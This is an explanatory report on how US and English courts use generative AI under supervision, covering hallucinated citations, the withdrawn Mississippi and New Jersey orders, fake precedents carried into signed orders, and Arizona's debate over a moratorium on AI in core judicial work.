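# Supervised use of AI by judges and courts: the frameworks, the case for limited use and the open design questions

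## How a ruling is made and where AI can enter the work

Supervised use of artificial intelligence (AI) by courts means that judges and their staff give software limited tasks, such as summarising the parties' papers or preparing a first draft, while a person checks the output and the judge decides the case. Most of this software is generative AI, which writes text in reply to instructions. Since 2025, courts in the United States and in England and Wales have issued guidance on AI and begun testing it, and two US federal judges have had to correct rulings that contained AI errors. The Washington Post report *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* (Wu, April 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. The harm an AI error can do depends on the stage of the ruling at which it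 occurs and on who reads the result afterwards.

### One motion, from filing to appeal

The following example is close to one that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sketched for Wu. A 61-year-old woman loses her job and sues her employer for age discrimination in a district court, the federal trial court. After the two sides exchange evidence, the employer files a motion, or formal request, for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Much of civil justice happens through motions. Fewer than 2% of federal civil suits go to trial, according to the *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a manual from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training agency.

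The papers arrive at the office of the clerk of court, the administrator responsible for the official records. When the suit began, staff there gave it a number and assigned it at random to a judge. A docket clerk now records the motion, and the office sends it to that judge. Software could sort the documents, manage the calendar and write standard notices. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines by five judges and a professor, lists all of these among possible uses.

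In chambers, the judge's own office, a law clerk takes over. Law clerks are lawyers who research and draft for the judge, many of them on one- or two-year terms. The Handbook warns them that the parties almost always present the facts incompletely or with a slant, so the clerk must compare the two versions and test both against the exhibits and sworn testimony. The judge discusses the motion with the clerk and is the check on the clerk's summary of the facts. AI is already used at this step. Rodriguez told Wu that a tool instantly produces a chronology that would take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour. In the discrimination case, he would upload everything and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool misses the one remark that matters, deep in a deposition (a transcript of testimony taken before trial), only someone who reads the transcript will find out.

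Legal research comes next. Each side's brief, its written argument, cites the precedents that favour it, and the law clerk looks for what both have left out. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, told Wu that she asks an AI tool for the controlling authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, uses one to check whether the parties' filings cite good law. A judge or law clerk can check the tool's answer by following its link and reading the case. Some judges have no team of clerks, so the person who queries the tool may also be the only person who checks its answers.

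For the hearing, the law clerk may write a bench memo, often only a page or two, covering the case's history, the facts, the issues and each side's arguments. The memo is meant to help the judge get past the parties' advocacy, according to Georgetown Law's *The Trial Court Bench Memorandum* (2020). An AI tool can condense the briefs for the memo, and Rodriguez sometimes asks one to suggest questions or identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. According to the Handbook, some judges do not want their clerks' views on the outcome, and others discourage conclusions until after argument. The same caution seems to apply to a recommendation from software.

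The judge then decides, either aloud in court or later in writing. Jessner, Patterson and Rodriguez all said they do not rely on AI for this.

After the judge decides, a law clerk may write the order from samples of earlier orders, or the winning side's lawyer may write it for the court to review. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025) describes a longer exchange for full opinions, in which the clerk outlines, the judge comments and the clerk drafts. The three judges also use AI at this stage, once they have decided, and edit its text much as they would a template. The Handbook says a common mistake with templates is to adapt an old order without making all the necessary changes.

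The review process the Handbook describes is laborious. A law clerk checks every factual statement against the original transcripts and documents rather than relying on the briefs, confirms that each cited case supports the point it is cited for, and checks that the opinion addresses the losing side's arguments. Ideally, a second law clerk who did not write the draft checks the citations. AI can proofread at this stage. But the procedure developed around drafters who had read the file and could explain where a sentence came from. When AI writes the draft, there may be no one who has read the file, unless the clerk reads it anyway.

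After the judge signs the order, the clerk's office enters it in the record and notifies the lawyers. When the ruling is published, AI can also write summaries for the public. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a National Center for State Courts (NCSC) report that draws on interviews with 13 judges in late 2025, lists these summaries among the benefits.

If the employee loses, they can appeal. Law clerks and staff attorneys, who work for the whole appeals court, prepare memoranda on the case and could use AI for the same tasks as their counterparts in the trial court. A panel of judges checks their work and decides the appeal. An appeal is a late and expensive way to find an error, and the judgment may take effect before the appeal is decided.

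### Two kinds of circuit court, and who makes the rules

Americans often call the court that hears this appeal a circuit court. The federal system has thirteen courts of appeals, and most of them cover a region called a circuit. But in Florida, Illinois and Wisconsin, a circuit court is the general state trial court, where cases begin. Patterson's court, Florida's 14th Circuit Court, is one of these trial courts. An AI policy from "a circuit court" may therefore concern judges who review other courts' rulings or a single judge who hears the witnesses.

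Several levels of the judiciary can make such policies. An individual judge can set rules for chambers, as Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, did by prohibiting generative AI for research and drafting. A court can set rules for its own judges, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court has announced a one-year pilot for certain civil motions. A state supreme court can usually set policy for the courts of its state. The Judicial Conference of the United States, a group of judges under the Chief Justice, is the national body for the federal courts, but regional councils and the courts themselves do much of the governing. The Handbook adds that a chief judge has no authority over how other judges decide their cases, which suggests that a central policy can more easily control what software a court buys than how a judge reasons with it. England and Wales has a single guidance document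 for all judicial office holders, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) announced a new version that October.

### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a source

Generative AI that writes text usually uses a large language model. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the model on a huge collection of documents until the model can estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. To answer a question, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words or characters. Because the model works with probabilities, the same question can get different answers on different days. In *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters?*, Tumbridge and Peake quote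 a speech in which the senior English judge Sir Colin Birss made this point.

A chatbot generates its answer without looking anything up, unless the product adds a search. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines why models fill the gaps with falsehoods. A model learns regular patterns, such as spelling, very well, but arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from the first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The form of a case citation (two names, a volume, a page, a year) is regular and easy to imitate, but the link between a particular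 case and a particular number is arbitrary. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues do not regard invention as inevitable. But most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of those from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinations, meaning the case did not exist or its name and number did not match. The rate fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

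Legal research products add a retrieval step. The software first searches a collection of real cases and statutes, then gives the model the question and the passages it found. The model composes an answer from those passages, usually with links the reader can open. This makes a wholly invented case less likely, but the model still writes by prediction, and the search can return the wrong passages. Wu reports a 2024 Stanford study in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies replied that their products have improved significantly since.

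More recently, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The best, built on GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% of answers about the civil code and 20% of those about data protection. Systems built on a small open model did so in up to 48% of answers. These were research systems tested on European statutes, so the rates do not transfer to a commercial product in an American court. On data protection, the best system's answers contained about 18 separate claims on average, and only 1.5% of claims were faulty, yet one answer in five contained a fault. A reviewer who checks only a few claims will therefore usually find them correct, even when the answer contains a fault. In a set of questions written by legal experts, those built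 on a false legal assumption produced high error rates, and a one-sided brief can easily introduce doubtful assumptions.

An invented case is at least easy to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. Liu and colleagues also collected other citation errors from real filings: real case names attached to another case's number, wrong page references, altered quotations, and real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. When they had AI models check citations, GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly reports that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

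### The risks that frameworks try to contain

Most of the following risks appear in the guidelines by Dixon and colleagues or in the NCSC interviews. The examples are all hypothetical and use the age-discrimination case.

- Fabricated citations are cases, quotations or holdings that the AI made up or misattributed. The draft order relies on an age-discrimination precedent that no court ever decided.
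- Errors about the record misstate or omit what the parties filed or what witnesses said; *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as the two things a checker most needs to see. The summary has the supervisor admitting a remark that he denied under oath.
- Leaks of confidential data occur when court material reaches people with no right to it. A law clerk pastes the employee's sealed medical records into a public chatbot, whose developer may train on them or pass them on.
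- Bias is a systematic tilt for or against a group, often inherited from training data. The tool describes a hesitant older witness as confused and a hesitant younger one as careful.
- Information from outside the record is material that neither party put before the court and neither can answer. The tool mentions layoffs at another of the employer's plants, which it took from a news site.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency on which there is separate experimental evidence. The clerk opens ten citations, finds them sound and lets the eleventh through.
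- Judgment passes from judge to tool when the software in effect makes the choice. The judge asks which side has the better case before reading the papers, then writes reasons for the answer.
- Loss of skill follows when judges and clerks stop doing the work themselves. A clerk who has only ever edited machine drafts fails to notice that the controlling case is missing.
- Loss of public confidence can follow even from a correct ruling. The employee learns that software drafted the order and concludes that nobody read her evidence.

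Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A secure tool keeps the medical records private but may still misreport the deposition, and even a perfect citation check doesn't stop a judge from letting the software decide who wins.

### Limited, reviewed use

The arrangement that most frameworks favour has three parts: a set of permitted tasks, a required review, and a responsible judge.

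Permitted tasks exclude the core judicial function, which is to find the facts, weigh the evidence, apply the law and decide the outcome. Frameworks differ on which tasks they permit. Dixon and colleagues accept legal research if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm summary, the guidance in England and Wales accepts summaries and administrative tasks but warns against research and analysis. Neither approach fully separates permitted tasks from the judicial function, because summarizing evidence involves selecting which facts the judge will notice.

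Required review means that a named person checks the output against the record and the law before the court uses it. Checking only that a draft makes sense does not meet that standard, since these systems are most reliable at producing fluent text. Dixon and colleagues call for human verification in every judicial use of AI.

Judges are responsible for everything issued under their names, whether a person or software drafted it. All 13 judges in the NCSC interviews agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". NCSC chose them as early adopters, so they don't represent judges in general, but it is significant that even enthusiasts accept this limit. The principle predates AI. The Handbook quotes a judge who pointed out that the judge, not the law clerk, had received the President's commission and taken the oath.

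## Court orders issued with AI errors

On 23 July 2025, two federal judges in unrelated cases withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false statements in them. Neither judge mentioned AI at the time. Both disclosed its use in October, in letters answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The letters are the best evidence on how an AI-assisted draft got past a court's existing review process, though they are short and each is a judge's account of a mistake in his own chambers.

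### The Mississippi order

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* challenges a Mississippi law that prohibits diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

Two days later the state attorney general's office asked him to correct it, and the plaintiffs did not object. Corder (2025), in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law*, reports complaints that the order named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants, recited allegations that were not in the lawsuit, quoted words that do not appear in the law, and relied on four people's declarations (sworn written statements) that were not in the record. According to *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), two of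 the supposed plaintiffs, the Mississippi Library Association and the Delta Sigma Theta sorority, had never been part of the case. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that the attorney general's office found no support for the order's statement that faculty at Jackson State University had received instructions not to discuss gender theory.

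Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a version stamped 20 July and took the original off the public docket. When the state asked him to post both versions, he refused. He called the mistakes clerical, which federal procedure allows a judge to correct, and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted". The replacement still cited a 1974 appeals court decision that Vance and Bose could not find. They concluded that either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong.

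In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources, to pull together public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, in which software checks the citations and law clerks verify the software's work. This early draft reached the docket without that review, and Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

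A Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop that the tool had been 1.84% inaccurate that day and that users should check its work (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*). That figure is hard to apply to a court order without knowing what the company counts as an inaccuracy.

Wingate also defended the word "clerical", explaining that someone had failed to confirm certain information but that the legal reasoning and the result were sound. Grassley (2025) had already rejected the label, arguing that non-existent quotations and absent witnesses are substantive errors. Grassley's argument seems stronger. A judge who blocks a law before trial has to find a threat of harm, and a false statement about what professors may teach bears directly on that finding.

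### The New Jersey opinion

The second ruling came from Julien Neals, a judge in the District of New Jersey. In *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, investors allege that a drug company's directors and officers misled them while the company sought federal approval for a remedy for catheter-related infections. The company asked Neals to dismiss the case, and on 30 June 2025 his court issued an opinion denying the request.

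On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to the judge about three kinds of error, which Grassley (2025) set out in his own letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It quoted earlier court decisions that did not contain the quoted words. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss some of those cases when they had dismissed them. The misattributed statements mattered because what the defendants had told investors was central to the suit, which alleged that investors were misled. The misstated outcomes made the precedents look more favourable to the investors than they were.

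Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without disclosing it. This broke a strict law school policy and Neals's existing ban on generative AI, which he had communicated only orally. As in Mississippi, an early draft then went onto the docket before the usual review. An anonymous source had given Reuters much the same account in the summer, so Neals's version has some outside support.

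Neals took the opinion down the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one in August, again refusing to dismiss the case. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals replied by pointing to a footnote that acknowledges the inadvertent release of a draft. The sentence he quoted does not mention AI or the false quotations.

### Where the checks failed

Both chambers released a draft without first putting it through their review process. Neither judge said who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it first, so it is hard to attribute the failure to one person. The law clerk and the intern produced the errors, but the drafts would have done little damage if they had stayed in chambers.

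New Jersey had a ban on AI, but the intern ignored it. In Mississippi, Wingate described no rule against AI, and a ban would have prevented any errors Perplexity introduced if the clerk had obeyed it. A required review would probably have caught most of the errors in both rulings, since comparing the names in an order with the names on the case takes minutes. Both judges already had a practice of requiring review, but they had nothing to stop a draft from being filed before the review was complete.

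The two remedies differ:

| | Wingate | Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk, with Perplexity | A law school intern, with ChatGPT |
| Time before withdrawal | 3 days | 23 days |
| Earlier rule on AI | None described | Unwritten ban on research and drafting |
| New rule on AI | None described | Written ban for law clerks and interns |
| New review | A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before it goes to the judge; staff print all cited cases and attach them to the final draft | An enhanced version of the existing multi-level review, without details |

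Wingate's practice of attaching printed cases to draft rulings would have been more useful in New Jersey than in his own court. A reader can check a printed decision to see whether the judge granted the motion and whether a quotation is there. But most of the known errors in the Mississippi order concerned parties, witnesses and the wording of a statute, which printed cases would not expose. Catching those errors depends on the second law clerk opening the docket and the statute and noticing what the first clerk missed. If the printouts are missing, whoever files the ruling can also see that the draft is not final.

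A written ban removes the excuse of not having heard the rule. It does little to prevent concealment, which was the problem in New Jersey, because a judge cannot tell from a fluent draft how an intern researched it. The ban also leaves some AI in chambers. Neals exempted ordinary research tools with built-in AI that users cannot avoid, and his citation-checking software uses AI too. He presented the ban as a stopgap until the federal courts adopt permanent policies. The judiciary had issued interim guidance on 31 July, eight days after both withdrawals.

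### When the false citation comes from a party

A court can also issue a fabricated citation without using AI itself. When one side's lawyer drafts the order, the judge can sign it with a fictitious case still in it.

A Georgia trial court appears to have issued an order containing AI errors in a divorce case. The husband told the court he could not find his wife, so he published a notice of the divorce, and the court entered a final judgment in July 2022. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not looked for her properly. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, and that she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. In the lawyer's brief on appeal, 11 of the 15 citations were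 either invented or irrelevant.

The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. When a hearing has no transcript, as in this case, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases in the order defeated that presumption, but made no finding on "who (or what)" had put them there, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

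The result was different in *Joan Pablo Torres Campos v. Leslie Ann Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal decision officially titled *In re the Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz*. After the couple separated, Torres wanted shared custody of a dog named Kyra. Munoz's lawyer, who was also her cousin, relied on two cases about emotional well-being and stability. One was a nonexistent Supreme Court decision described in a blogger's article on Reddit. The other had the name of a real case about spousal support but a false citation, apparently generated by AI. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write the order. The lawyer included both cases, and the commissioner signed the order.

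The losing side's lawyer wrote two fake precedents against her client into the order. Nobody objected until the case was on appeal, at least eleven months after the hearing. By then Munoz's lawyer was citing the cases to the appeals court, and she later explained that she had assumed the trial court had vetted them. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for this process, in which a fake case gains credibility by passing through real legal documents. A judge's signature adds the most credibility, which is one reason for judges to check the citations before signing, even when both sides seem to agree on the law.

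The appeals court held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses their discretion. But it left the order standing because Torres had forfeited the objection when his lawyer drafted the order and failed to raise the problem. It fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000. Some later accounts go further than the ruling did. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a San Diego judge described the decision as a reprimand of a trial judge and a warning that signing unchecked AI-generated work is grounds for discipline. The court found legal error and insisted that courts as well as parties must verify citations, but its opinion contains neither the reprimand nor the warning.

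Eight days later the court added a passage on California's AI standard for judges, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces. The standard appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use generative AI, but the court considered it equally important to check citations in proposed orders from lawyers. A framework limited to the court's own tools, such as a ban on AI in chambers or a list of approved products, would not have helped Torres or the wife in Georgia.

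Some judges make the parties responsible for checking. Schwall (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, set rules for briefs and proposed orders in his Georgia courtroom 11 days after *Shahid*. This approach only works if lawyers do the checking they certify and judges read the warnings they get from the other side. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a protective order for her son. The father's brief cited a fictitious case and misstated the legal definition of abuse, and her lawyer promptly told the judge about both. The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied the faulty passage almost word for word, down to a missing space. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge. Its opinion did not mention AI, and the fictitious case may have come from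 somewhere else, but a judge who copies a brief after a specific warning would let an AI error through just as easily.

### What Grassley asked of the judiciary

Grassley's letters of 6 October gave the judges a week to answer. They were oversight inquiries, not subpoenas, as News From The States noted of the one to Wingate. Grassley asked which tools staff had used, whether they had entered confidential information, how the rulings had been reviewed and why the review had missed each error. He also asked both judges to put the original rulings back on the docket. Wingate refused, and Neals also kept his out of public view. Both argued that people, including those without lawyers, might cite a faulty ruling. A clear "withdrawn" label would have addressed that reasonable worry and let the public see what had changed.

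Grassley complained partly about unequal treatment. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities got into a brief, but Wingate had declined to explain his own order at all. Frohock, a law professor quoted by Vance and Bose, made the same point in July, saying that lawyers cannot demand explanations from judges the way judges can from them.

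The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reproduces a Senate speech Grassley gave after the replies arrived. He called on every federal judge to adopt formal measures against AI misuse in chambers. He wanted the Judicial Conference and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal courts' central support agency, to quickly produce "decisive and meaningful guidance". He warned that Congress would step in if the courts failed to fix the problem. He did not ask for a ban, and accepted that AI may have some role in preliminary legal research.

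### How common such errors are

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. The two federal rulings came to light because lawyers noticed problems, and nobody has counted the AI-assisted rulings that were sound or the faulty ones that went unchallenged. The survey of federal judges cited by Wu measures AI use, not mistakes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track at the national level how often judges act on suspected AI errors, even in filings by lawyers and parties.

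Rough signs suggest that errors have many chances to enter orders by the second route, through lawyers' filings. Harry Surden, a law professor, told the conference that Saxena covered that there were at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers filing briefs with fabricated citations. It is unknown how many of those false cases reached an order, and judges may be reluctant to help establish the number. A survey of 135 San Diego County judges got replies from only 10 to 12 percent, around 15 people, and most judges were unwilling to discuss their use of AI.

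The known cases also lean towards errors that are easy to prove, such as the mention of a sorority that never joined the lawsuit, rather than gaps in a summary. Errors also surface only if someone checks for them. Grassley noted that the parties in both federal cases had the money and legal talent to push back, and he feared that the truth might never come out if the litigant were poor or self-represented. The dog case suggests he may be too optimistic about lawyers, since both sides had one and the fake precedents still went uncorrected through the hearing, the order and the first round of filings on appeal.

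## Ban or supervised testing: Arizona's choice and the arguments on each side

After rulings like those in Mississippi and New Jersey, a court system might reasonably keep generative AI out of judges' work until someone has studied it, or it could let judges use it under supervision and learn from the results. Arizona's judges publicly debated the choice in the first half of 2026, and the state's supreme court declined to impose a ban.

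### The proposed moratorium

On 12 January 2026, Andrew Jacobs, a judge on the Arizona Court of Appeals, petitioned the state supreme court for a new rule that would place a moratorium on generative AI for core judicial work until the end of 2029. This would allow further study before any use (*R-26-0020 Petition to Add Ariz. R. Supreme Ct. 135*, Jacobs, 2026).

The Arizona Supreme Court's docket, *R-26-0020 Rule 135, Rules of the Supreme Court* (2026), lists eleven comments from judges, lawyers and others. Fifteen current or retired judges and court commissioners, nine from the Court of Appeals and six from trial courts, joined Jacobs in supporting the moratorium. Appeals judges may be more cautious because they see other courts' mistakes, or Jacobs may have found it easier to persuade his own colleagues. The State Bar and the presiding judge of the trial court in Maricopa County, which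 includes Phoenix, also commented, but the titles of their filings do not indicate whether they support the moratorium.

Christopher Staring, chief judge of the appeals court's second division and chair of the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct, wrote in support of the ban. He argued that using generative AI for core judicial work creates an unreasonable risk of breaking two ethics rules, one requiring judges to promote public confidence in the judiciary and the other requiring them to work competently and diligently. Lawyers around the country had already embarrassed themselves with AI, and he feared that even an innocent mistake of that kind by a judge would damage confidence in Arizona's courts.

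Kevin Heade, an Arizona lawyer, objected mainly to secret and untested use of AI. He wanted a moratorium and disclosure rules so that courts could study AI and eventually use it safely. David Berrey, another commenter, thought a pause would leave courts handling a flood of AI-assisted filings with 2024 tools. He wanted judges to have the best tools available, with disclosure, training and internal audits. He also asked how anyone would determine whether AI had been involved in a ruling, which is hard to do under any policy.

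Arizona already had some rules on AI in its courts. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Interim AI Policy* (2024) listed approved tools and required employees to get a judge's permission before using AI on that judge's work. The Arizona Code of Judicial Administration's *AI Governance Code* covers everyone from judges to interns and volunteers, and its definition of internal court content includes draft opinions and orders. A change to the judicial ethics code took effect eleven days before Jacobs filed his petition. According to LLRX's *Courts Adapt to the Challenges of Generative AI*, the code's commentary now counts the use of technology, and knowledge of its benefits and risks, as part of a judge's competence. Under the moratorium, judges would have had to learn those benefits and risks without using generative AI in their most important work.

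### What the supreme court did instead

The supreme court declined to ban judges from using AI. It asked its Steering Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, which had commented on the petition, to recommend any rules or administrative orders needed to give judges "clear, workable standards" and to maintain public trust that AI has not replaced human decision-making (ABC15, *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). The committee must send a status report by 1 March 2027. In the meantime, judges can keep using AI under the existing rules.

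The committee seems more likely to recommend conditions for using AI than a long pause. The court's description of the committee, *Arizona Steering Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts*, calls AI transformative and its opportunities unprecedented, and says courts should integrate the technology in an organised way.

This arrangement is supervised use, but it will be a test only if someone records the results. The request that ABC15 quotes is for standards, with no mention of error counts or a comparison with unaided work. Without such figures, the committee could report in March that judges like the tools and still not know whether the judges' rulings are as accurate as before.

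### The case for limited, reviewed use

Supporters of judicial AI can be cautious. In *AI in Chambers*, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court separate from the federal Fifth Circuit, offers a framework for judges who have already decided to explore these tools. He does not recommend that every judge start, and says waiting may be right for many.

His principle is that AI "belongs in the workflow, but not on the bench". The tools can organise filings, condense briefs, summarise transcripts and speed up drafting, but they cannot think like a judge, understand nuance or weigh a witness's credibility. The judge therefore controls each phase of the work and is fully responsible for getting it right. Dixon and colleagues, including the professor Maura Grossman, wrote guidelines for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, and these also depend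 on human checking.

The argument for this position runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts have more work than their judges can finish promptly, and delay harms the people who are waiting.
2. Routine preparation takes up much of judges' and law clerks' time, and AI can do it faster.
3. Judges and their staff will use AI whatever the rules are, and a ban hides that use.
4. For suitable tasks, the judge can check the output against the record or the law.

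Courts should therefore permit AI for those tasks, require the check and leave the decision to the judge.

All four premises are factual, and courts could measure each of them. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that faster rulings justify the remaining risk of error. The factual argument has a gap too, because AI saves time only if using it and checking its output take less time than doing the work by hand.

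### Do courts need the time, and does AI save it?

Few people dispute that courts are overloaded. Staring, a former trial judge, acknowledged the demands on trial judges but rejected AI as a solution "at this time". The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) describes a short-staffed court system with a workload crisis. It quotes Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes the drafting tool Los Angeles is testing, on a "paper blizzard" that is growing as chatbots help more people sue without a lawyer. Klapper has a financial interest in this claim, but courts can check it by counting filings from self-represented litigants before and after chatbots became common.

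Those figures would not show that faster drafting reduces delay. Suppose a motion waits four months for a hearing and another two weeks for a written order. Halving the drafting time would bring the ruling forward by one week. The same tool could help much more in a court where orders are delayed after hearings because the judge has no law clerk. To predict the benefit, a court would need to know where its cases wait.

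There is also some agreement that AI can speed up routine work. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, criticises the use of AI to generate rulings but thinks it could save judges time on repetitive tasks, such as assessing motions for summary judgment. Sarah Smith, an Illinois trial judge, told the National Law Review (*Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*) that AI leaves her more time to "actually do the judging". Pilots can test these impressions, but only if they time the whole task, including checking the AI's output.

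Suppose a law clerk spends five hours reading the file on a motion, three hours writing a draft order and two hours checking it. If AI writes the draft, the clerk still has to read the file to check it properly, and the check might take three hours instead of two because nobody can explain where each sentence came from. The total falls from ten hours to eight. If the clerk skips the reading, the total falls to three hours, but nobody is likely to notice what the draft left out. In this invented example, a court could report saving seven hours, but five of them would come from skipping the reading that a proper check requires.

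### Does a ban only hide the use?

Good evidence shows that judges and their staff already use AI. The survey that Wu cites found that most responding federal judges had tried it, and the intern in Neals's chambers used ChatGPT despite a ban.

One intern breaking the rule in New Jersey doesn't show that bans fail. Nobody knows how many others obeyed similar rules, and a ban that prevents most use may still be worthwhile. An anonymous survey of law clerks and interns, in courts with and without bans, would provide much better evidence than anecdotes about people who got caught.

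Permitting AI use does not make it visible either. Wingate described no ban in his chambers, yet the public learned that Perplexity had been used there only after a senator wrote to him. A court that wants to make AI use visible needs disclosure or records of who used which tool. But records from the court's own software would miss a clerk who uses a chatbot on a personal phone.

A general disclosure that AI was used may not be enough. ABC15 reports that Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner, released a man arrested for drunk driving because a notice on the state trooper's report said AI had helped write it. The notice also said the content reflected the trooper's own observations, but Fenzel could not tell how much of the account the AI had written, so he could not decide whether there was probable cause for the arrest. That case concerned police evidence, where the law requires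 a judge to assess the facts behind an arrest. Still, a losing party who reads that AI "assisted" with a ruling would know just as little about what the judge had done.

### Can the judge check the result?

This premise is the most important of the four, because a court should not use software whose errors it cannot find, however large its backlog. Whether the premise is true depends on the task.

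Some errors take more knowledge to catch than a false quotation, which is easy to spot by opening the case. At a legislative hearing covered in KANW's *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use* (2026), state senator Antoinette Sedillo Lopez said she had asked an AI tool a legal question and it had answered from a bill that never passed. She noticed because it was her own bill. A reviewer who checked only that the document existed would have missed the error, because catching it required checking whether the bill had become law.

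Omissions, such as the missed remark in the age-discrimination case, are even harder to catch. The reviewer has no sentence or link to check, so they must do the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

Whether a task is routine is a poor test of whether to permit AI to do it. Compiling a chronology of the evidence is routine, but checking it for gaps takes a lot of work. Finding a case that supports a known legal rule sounds closer to a judge's own work, but the judge can check the result by reading the case in a few minutes. It would be safer to permit tasks according to how much effort it takes to find a serious error. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in summaries and drafts, giving them to judges or law clerks under ordinary time pressure, and counting how many they catch.

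### The case for waiting

The argument for a pause begins with the kind of error AI tools make, and its supporters can accept that courts are overloaded and that AI saves time. In *Generative AI* (2024), a guide for lawyers and judges, the Arizona Steering Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts cautions that generative AI quickly produces work that may look thorough and competent. An awkward sentence or a missing page can make a supervisor suspicious of a human draft, but a false AI draft may show no such signs. Other people's money, liberty or children would be at stake, and the law professor Eric Posner objects that judges cannot gamble on tools known to invent things.

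A serious objection to testing AI on live cases is that the litigants have not agreed to take part. A patient in a drug trial learns about the risks and can refuse, but a litigant whose judge is trying out new software usually can't choose another judge and may never learn about the software. An appeal offers some protection, but only to people who notice the error and can afford to challenge it.

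Supporters can reply that litigants do not consent to law clerks either. Rob Oftring, the Los Angeles court's spokesman, makes this comparison, pointing out that research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafts without replacing the judge's independent role. Judges have indeed always relied on other people's work, but a judge can ask a law clerk why a fact is missing and get an answer from someone who read the file. A clerk's blind spot also affects only one chambers, whereas a tool used statewide could repeat the same slant in every courtroom.

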